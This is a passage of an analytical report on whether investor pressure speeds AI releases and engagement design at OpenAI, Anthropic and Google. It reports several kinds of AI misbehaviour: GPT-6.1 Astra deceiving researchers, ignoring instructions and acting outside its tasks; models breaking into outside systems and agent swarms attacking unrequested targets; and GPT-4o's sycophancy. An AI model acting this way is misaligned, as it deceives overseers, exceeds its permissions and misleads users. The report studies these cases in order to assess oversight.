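These structures are good at preventing a shareholder revolt. Anthropic's investors could all vote for a faster release schedule and still lose. OpenAI's investors have a little more power. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27% and everyone else 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would have required the votes of Microsoft and about 84% of the shares held by everyone else, and the foundation would then choose the replacement.

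Investors seem willing to accept weak voting rights. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, according to data from finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, shares in such technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the best prospects can demand the most control, so this difference doesn't show that founder control makes companies better.

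No voting structure removes a company's need for money. If Anthropic's trust replaced four directors, the new ones would face the same compute contracts. Google's Anthropic shares carry no votes, yet Google can delay part of a promised $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A founder with a permanent voting majority can refuse to hurry, but can't make anyone buy the next batch of shares at the old price.

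Founder control also doesn't protect against pressure from the founders themselves. If they believe that fast growth is essential to the mission, their majority lets them outvote the other shareholders, one of the few groups that could object.

### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured how investors' expectations affect the safety decisions of frontier AI companies. Economists have studied similar pressure elsewhere for decades, mostly by asking whether listed companies neglect the long term.

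For the best-known survey, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if profit looked likely to fall short of the target near the end of a quarter. They also interviewed 20 other executives. About 80% of those surveyed said they would cut optional spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. Because these answers describe what executives said they would do, the survey can't show how often they did it or how much damage it caused.

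Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares the behaviour of US companies that completed an IPO with that of companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The two groups could differ in other ways, so Bernstein used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after filing to isolate the IPO's effect. A fall in the market makes a company more likely to withdraw but shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its patents years later. In the five years after an IPO, companies produced about as many patents as they would have without it, but those patents received about 40% fewer citations. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms.

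The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. If the same holds for AI companies, founder control should give Anthropic some protection. The departures are a more worrying precedent, because Anthropic's safety work depends on a few researchers who may soon be rich enough to leave.

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing: A Puzzle?* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Private companies also responded much more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if listed companies invested less because they feared that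 reaction.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, is the study most directly about safety. It compares analysts' forecasts with US workplace injury records. Injury rates were higher at companies that only just met the forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that only just met them had also increased workloads and cut optional spending. This is a correlation, but the pattern is specific and hard to explain without pressure to meet the forecasts.

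### Studies that find no such harm

Other researchers have found the opposite, sometimes with better data. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US corporate tax returns to compare listed and private companies. After weighting the two groups to make them comparable, they found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Companies also shifted investment towards research after an IPO and away from it when they left the stock market. Tax returns cover the whole range of US corporations, and Asker and his colleagues' figures leave out research spending, so these findings seriously challenge the claim that listing makes companies short-sighted.

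Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) may explain part of the disagreement. Listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than private ones in industries that need a lot of outside money, but not in industries that could pay for investment from their own cash. Frontier AI companies need a lot of outside money. An IPO may make them less dependent on the next private round but put them under new pressure every quarter.

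Studies of reporting frequency also conflict. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that US companies invested much less after they were made to report more often between 1950 and 1970. But in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shiva Rajgopal found no noticeable change in investment after Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007. Executives in the survey Rajgopal co-wrote said they would cut research to meet a target, but what executives say may differ from what companies do.

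The research makes investor pressure plausible, but it can't show whether that pressure caused a particular decision. It also provides little evidence about the direction of the effect at an AI company, because most of these studies test whether companies invest too little, while critics of AI companies usually complain that they build and release too much. Only the injury study is about safety, and it covers harm to a company's own staff, not the people all over the world whom a badly tested model can harm.

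### A four-part test

A claim that investors' expectations caused a decision should face four questions:

1. Was there a financial event nearby, such as a funding round, an IPO or a payment deadline?
2. Did the decision depart from the company's own rule?
3. Do documents or witnesses name money as the reason?
4. Would competition, benefit to users or belief in the mission explain the decision equally well?

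Timing is the easiest evidence to establish and the least informative. OpenAI signed its deal with SoftBank in late February 2026, closed a round in March, was in talks about another in late September and received the first money in early November. Slightly more than half of the days this year fell within 30 days of one of those events, so a release unrelated to fundraising would probably look suspicious if judged by timing alone. A deadline with a known sum attached, like SoftBank's, is much better evidence.

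Suppose somebody thinks there is a 25% chance that investors caused a decision. If 80% of the decisions investors cause fall near a financial event, and 56% of other decisions do too, learning of such an event raises that chance to only 32%. A document naming money as the reason is much rarer. If one turns up for 20% of the decisions investors cause and 2% of other decisions, finding it raises the chance from 25% to 77%. Apart from the 56%, these figures are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is probably about that large.

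A departure from the company's own rule is useful evidence because the rule suggests what the company would have done without the pressure. The rule has to be specific and predate the decision. If a company promises only to test a model "thoroughly", nobody can tell whether it broke the promise. A company can also rewrite the rule first and then follow the new version, so the same four questions have to be asked about the change of rule.

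The most useful documents are internal messages written before the decision, because the people writing them weren't yet defending it. Former employees know things outsiders don't, but some have grievances or work for competitors. Failing to find a document proves little, because most internal messages stay private unless a court orders the company to hand them over.

Competition is the hardest alternative to rule out, because investors punish a company that loses customers to a rival. One way to separate competition from investor pressure is to look at Google DeepMind, which faces the same rivals but can draw on Alphabet's profits. If Google makes the same choice at about the same time, competition is the more likely reason. If only the companies that need outside money make it, investors probably influenced it. User benefit and investor pressure are easiest to tell apart when they conflict,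 such as when a change raises revenue but leaves users worse off. Belief in the mission is also hard to test, since a company can defend almost any way of making money by saying it is necessary for the mission.

OpenAI's restructuring easily passes the first three parts of the test. Up to $20 billion depended on a deadline, OpenAI gave up profit caps it had once presented as part of its mission, and both OpenAI and SoftBank cited the money in writing. OpenAI's appeal to its mission is consistent with this explanation, because it argued that the mission needed investors' money. The evidence that investors changed how OpenAI divides its profits is therefore about as strong as such evidence gets. The evidence that they prompted the abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control is much weaker, because SoftBank paid in full even though OpenAI dropped the plan.

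## Judging whether investors' expectations speed up releases

If investors' expectations speed up releases, models should come out closer together and with less testing as valuations rise. Both have happened at OpenAI, but the people who explained why mostly blamed competition from Google. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model despite strong financial reasons to hurry.

### Counting releases

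The table's whole-number column shows only the gaps between releases such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last two columns average the gaps between all numbered versions of a company's main model, leaving out small models and those made only for coding. The recent averages cover GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 for OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.5 for Anthropic and the four Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026 for Google.

| Company | Whole-number generations | Months between them | Average gap, 2023–24 | Recent average gap |
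|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-6 (September 2026) | 29, 13 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 5 (summer 2026) | 4, 8, 15, about 14 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023) to Gemini 4 (about October 2026) | 12, 11, 10 | 6 months | About 2 weeks |

The three companies now release models two to twelve times as often as they did in 2023 and 2024, counting every version. If only whole-number versions count, OpenAI is the only one that has clearly sped up, and Anthropic has slowed down. Neither count measures progress well, because version numbers are a marketing choice and a company may now release in several smaller steps the improvements it once saved for one big launch.

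Google's two-week average is the most misleading figure in the table. A new generation of models usually comes in several sizes and prices, and Google launched its range over a few weeks. OpenAI did much the same in September with GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall. As a coding agent, it performed about as well as the leading Claude models at half the cost per task.

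A model's release date can also be unclear. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis while only selected users could try it. A company can also use a model in its own research for months before anyone outside sees it, so a later release doesn't necessarily mean slower development.

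### Shorter testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it. It spent about a week on that work for GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May 2024. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

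In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week with o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The nonprofit evaluator METR had three weeks with an early version of o3. Automated tests may have made OpenAI's process more efficient, as the company said, and a small update to a well-understood model probably needs less testing than a new one. But automated tests check for problems somebody has already thought of, so they are less likely to find the kind that testers took two months to discover in GPT-4.

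Neither the GPT-4o release nor the o3 release does well on the four-part test for investor influence. The four criteria are a financial event nearby, a departure from the company's own rule, a document or witness naming money, and no equally good alternative explanation. OpenAI's next funding round closed almost five months after GPT-4o came out. o3 came out 16 days after SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion with its partners, but the published condition on that money was about dividing profits, not releasing models. OpenAI's safety framework required tests but set no minimum number of days, so a short test didn't clearly break it.

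The people who described OpenAI hurrying its releases mostly gave competition as the reason. Deepa Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal*, in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch. She reported that testing lasted nine days. Her sources said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, although OpenAI's published assessment rated its persuasiveness within the permitted range. Criddle's sources also described pressure to keep up with competitors. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but only weak evidence that it did so because of investors.

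### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to very good reviews. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, and executives refused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for the launch date.

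Advertising was one of the projects Altman postponed. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of free users and no ads, so the delay suggests he wasn't mainly trying to show investors more revenue quickly. He gave up some revenue to avoid losing users to Google. But investors value OpenAI largely for the number of people who use ChatGPT, so keeping those users also protected its valuation. He also gave up little revenue, because OpenAI announced its first ad test in January.

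The memo is strong evidence about what prompted the decision, because Altman wrote it for staff before the launch and named a rival's product in it. OpenAI also had money at stake that month, since SoftBank owed it $22.5 billion by the end of the year. But OpenAI had already met the published condition for that payment when it completed its restructuring in October. Google's model is enough to explain the timing of the code red, without assuming pressure from investors.

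### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. After that, Mythos would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.8.

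Government officials influenced how access widened. At the end of April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve them. Anthropic said it aimed to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses. It now sells its most capable public models under the name Fable. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, two-fifths of the Mythos price.

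Anthropic kept its most capable model off the general market while its revenue run rate was more than doubling every two months. Investors didn't seem to object. In late May, seven weeks after the announcement, they valued the company at $965 billion, two and a half times its February valuation.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company was short of computers that spring, and a very large model uses a lot of capacity for each answer, so Anthropic may not have been able to serve everyone who wanted Mythos anyway. The announcement was also good advertising, because large companies around the world learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. The safety reason could still be genuine, but the Mythos case can't show how Anthropic would behave if holding back a model were expensive.

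### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because the company badly needed money. It was asking investors for at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and it was spending about twice what it earned. On 28 September it confirmed that it was withholding the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

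In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, after one of its unreleased models got into outside systems during an internal security test (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which meant it could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan (Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026)).

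This shortage of capacity lowered the cost of shelving GPT-6.1, because OpenAI was already turning away its best-paying customers. It had also launched three GPT-6 models that month. Still, by the end of November OpenAI's run rate was about $12 billion below its target, or $1 billion a month. Even if the missing model caused the whole shortfall, which is unlikely, the delay cost OpenAI at most $1 billion to $2 billion in sales before the replacement arrived. That is small compared with a $30 billion funding round, and a dangerous incident during the talks could have cost OpenAI far more.

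Investors may therefore have wanted the same thing as the safety team. The decision is still evidence against the simplest claim about deployment pressure, that a company in need of money will release whatever it has. OpenAI held back the release despite the financial event, apparently because it applied its own standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is harder to judge. OpenAI had more reason to hurry than in September, because sales had stopped growing and it had collected only part of the money it wanted. According to MarketWatch, investors were worried about its valuation and its ability to raise cash, and Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO price had added to the pressure. OpenAI had perhaps seven weeks to fix problems it had considered serious enough to cancel a launch. To tell whether the model got better or the standard got easier, outsiders would need results for both models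 on the same alignment tests, with the same pass mark.

### What critics and the companies say

Statements by current and former employees support the claim that money drives the race. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

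Anthropic now faces similar criticism. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that builds better AI, and the speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the whole industry towards self-improving AI.

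These people know the companies well, and many gave up valuable shares or good jobs to speak. But their public statements about money are mostly general. A former employee who can describe an overall incentive may not know why a company released a particular model on a particular day. Nobody has yet published a message from an executive telling staff to release a model because a funding round depends on it.

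The companies say safety now slows them down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says stricter requirements are delaying releases. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI had also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for written safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage.

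The release dates partly support OpenAI. Without the safety problems, GPT-6.1 would have come out about a month after GPT-6. Instead, customers waited roughly two months for the next version, which is OpenAI's average gap between releases since GPT-5. So the requirements made OpenAI slower than it had planned, but no slower than its recent pace.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled swarm could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators check the work, rather than stop development.

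Anthropic had explained in June why it wouldn't stop by itself. According to Quartz, it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, since others could carry on and training runs are easy to hide. A real slowdown would need several leading companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would take a small step alone. It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Some reports described a different decision, including *Anthropic is pausing the release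 of advanced AI models to improve safety*, in which Eadicicco (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei considers a six-week training delay a large sacrifice because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, the company would gain an extra year's worth of progress at its old pace every year, and a six-week delay would reduce that gain by about three months.

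Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Release dates can't show the effect of this use, since a model can speed up a company's research without ever going on sale. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much more powerful model for such research.

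### How the shares moved

The essay appeared shortly before the market opened. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and ended the day up almost 16%. On the fully diluted share count, the day's gain added roughly $260 billion to the company's value.

The rise in the share price doesn't by itself show that investors reward caution. Investors were also expecting a cybersecurity announcement, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to break encryption. The 7% rise at the open is the better measure of the reaction to the essay, though it would also include any reaction to the rumours. The shares had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, so large movements were common. There is no second case to compare, because Anthropic had no traded shares when Amodei published his September essay.

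Investors didn't punish a six-week delay. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no "material impacts" on revenue and wrote that investors already expected short delays. He thought that could change if the delays got longer.

The valuation formula gives a similar answer. Suppose the delay means Anthropic reaches the same revenue, at the same margin, six weeks later than planned. Investors who require 10% a year then lose six weeks of that return, or about 1.1%. At the share price before the essay, that was $18 billion, much less than the shares' ordinary daily movements. If customers switch to a competitor during the delay and Anthropic permanently loses 5% of its future revenue, the loss is about $83 billion.

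Investors who want the highest long-run value therefore have little reason to mind a delay if competitors wait too, since most of the loss from a delay comes from customers who leave. The argument is weaker for a company that is running out of cash or has to pay for unused computers. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic owes its suppliers about $8 billion every six weeks, though it can use much of the computing capacity this buys for other work while pretraining is delayed.

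### The theory of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the danger of competition between several teams trying to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

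The model also includes how much each team dislikes losing, which the paper calls enmity (e). A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which of them wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows each team's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. That gives it a payoff of about s − d, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s. It will take the risk if

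s − d > (1 − e) × s, or s > d ÷ e

The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than the lead divided by the enmity (d ÷ e) before it becomes worthwhile for the second team to overtake by being less careful. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the enmity rises to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25.

Pressure from rivals and pressure from investors affect different parts of this formula. When rivals catch up, the lead, d, shrinks. When a company has a trillion-dollar valuation to justify and hundreds of billions of dollars in bills, losing hurts more, so the enmity, e, grows. Halving the lead has the same effect on safety as doubling the enmity, so a rushed release alone isn't enough to tell which kind of pressure caused it. Enmity can also be high without any investors, if managers believe a rival would be reckless.

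Comparing Google with OpenAI provides some evidence about whether investors' expectations speed up releases, because Google depends much less on outside money. Google released four models in seven weeks, while OpenAI launched three in September. If two companies with such different finances behave alike, competition and the common practice of selling models in several sizes are likelier causes than investors' expectations. The comparison is imperfect because Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has shareholders to please.

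In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's ability. A team that can't see how close its rivals are may be more careful than one that knows it is slightly behind. Public rankings of AI models now update within days of a launch. OpenAI has also published its record of how well its models predict text, hoping to establish a common measure of progress. Such openness is harmful in the model if everyone keeps racing, but companies need it to enforce an agreement to slow down.

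The real race differs from the model because it has no single finish line and a careful company can win customers by being careful. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on care being a competitive advantage. He says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that help a company recruit or sell, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, which gives customers time to leave.

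Both companies now ask for rules that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI wants every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits, though it hasn't specified the first limit or how developers could pass it. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety has also improved. In September he noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. A common rule would remove much of the advantage of hurrying, whether the pressure comes from rivals or investors, because companies that waited would lose fewer customers to those that didn't.

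## Judging whether products are designed for engagement

A company can earn more from a model it has already released by getting people to use it more often or for longer. Designing or training a product for this purpose is called engagement optimization. One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's experience and several experiments show that training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic. The evidence that investors' expectations are the cause is much weaker, partly because the best-documented case happened before ChatGPT had ads.

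### What each source of income rewards

A company that sells ads by the view earns more when people use its product more. About 1.14 billion people a week use the ChatGPT plans that carry ads. If each of them had one more conversation a week with one ad in it, OpenAI would show 59 billion more ads a year. That would bring in $1.2 billion at $20 per thousand views, or $3.6 billion at $60, compared with a current ad revenue run rate of about $3 billion. OpenAI would earn this money whether or not the extra conversations helped anyone. Charging advertisers per click or per sale makes the time people spend less important, but gives the company a reason to steer them towards buying something.

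A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns more the longer subscribers stay. If 41% of them leave each year, as Rolfes estimates, someone on a $20 plan stays for about 2.4 years on average and pays $585. If only 30% left each year, the average total paid would rise to $800. But at Rolfes's estimate of $6 to $8 per million tokens generated, a subscriber who has the model write three million tokens a month costs the company roughly the whole fee. The most profitable subscribers are those who seldom use the service but would hate to lose it. The company therefore has a reason to limit heavy use and to make people feel attached to the model.

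Some people get attached to particular AI models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. A company that charges monthly can't easily ignore users who threaten to cancel, though OpenAI may simply have been listening to its customers.

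A company that charges per token earns more when customers use more tokens, whether or not the extra use helps them. If an agent's first attempt at a task costs 48 cents and it has to start again at the same cost, the customer pays 96 cents. The company also earns more if its model is long-winded. Competition limits the incentive to encourage unhelpful use, because businesses see the bill and can compare suppliers. Anthropic promotes Opus 5.5 partly on its lower cost per task, which suggests it isn't trying to inflate customers' bills. The incentive is stronger when the customer can't easily judge the result, or when the person using the model isn't the one paying.

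### How users' approval gets into a model

Users' approval can influence a model through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. Each answer's score usually combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.74. If approval counts for 30%, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. A small change in the weights can therefore change which answer the model learns to give, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

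Approval can also influence which version a company releases. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. If it releases the version that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever made them return, even if no user ratings entered the training. People return to products that flatter them as well as to useful ones, and a company can't tell the two apart from the return rate alone. In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

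### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

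OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

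The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

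OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good, and take its testers' impressions more seriously.

The episode is strong evidence that user approval can produce sycophancy in a widely used product, because OpenAI gave that explanation itself and had reason to prefer a less embarrassing one. The evidence for investor influence is weaker under the four-part test. The rollout began 24 days after SoftBank agreed to its large investment, but timing alone is weak evidence. The update conflicted with OpenAI's published guidelines, which discouraged sycophancy. But nobody has produced a document that names money as the reason, and a sincere belief that users preferred the new version would explain the launch equally well. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, although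 its test users had liked it.

### Reports of usage targets

Later reporting makes the commercial motive more plausible. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that people who tried the April update were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. They also reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too eager to keep the conversation going. If this is right, OpenAI saw before the launch that the update had improved retention as well as received favourable ratings.

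The same article reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, messaged staff to declare a "code orange" because of competition. He said the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff in his "code red" memo to make better use of "user signals", according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

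These memos are the best public evidence of a usage target at OpenAI. Managers wrote them for staff, and OpenAI announced its first ad test only a month after the code red. Still, both memos gave competition as the reason. Targets for daily users are also normal at internet companies, and staff could meet this one either by making answers faster and more accurate or by making the model more flattering.

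The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm to increase engagement. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI first instructed the model to refuse such conversations, then later to stay in them. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Crisis counsellors also try to keep people talking, so the change in instructions doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement.

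### The attorneys general's suits

In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company and Altman put speed to market and commercial gain above users' safety and ignored repeated warnings. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the complaint also addresses sycophancy in GPT-4o and cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the model told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio by itself is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is the correct answer to many questions.

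Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They say the chatbot then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). Oregon sued OpenAI over child safety in November (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

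OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Fortune notes that the incidents in the October suits may all predate it. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

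The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people about safety. They can win without proving that it designed ChatGPT for engagement, let alone that investors wanted it to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has even less to do with engagement, since it concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

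A separate investigation could reveal more about motives. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subpoena demands records on advertising, sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. Those records could include the kind of internal message that is missing from the GPT-4o case.

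Lawsuits also give investors a reason to prefer caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over social media's effects on teenagers. OpenAI would need six years to earn that much from ads at its present rate.

### Experiments on training for approval

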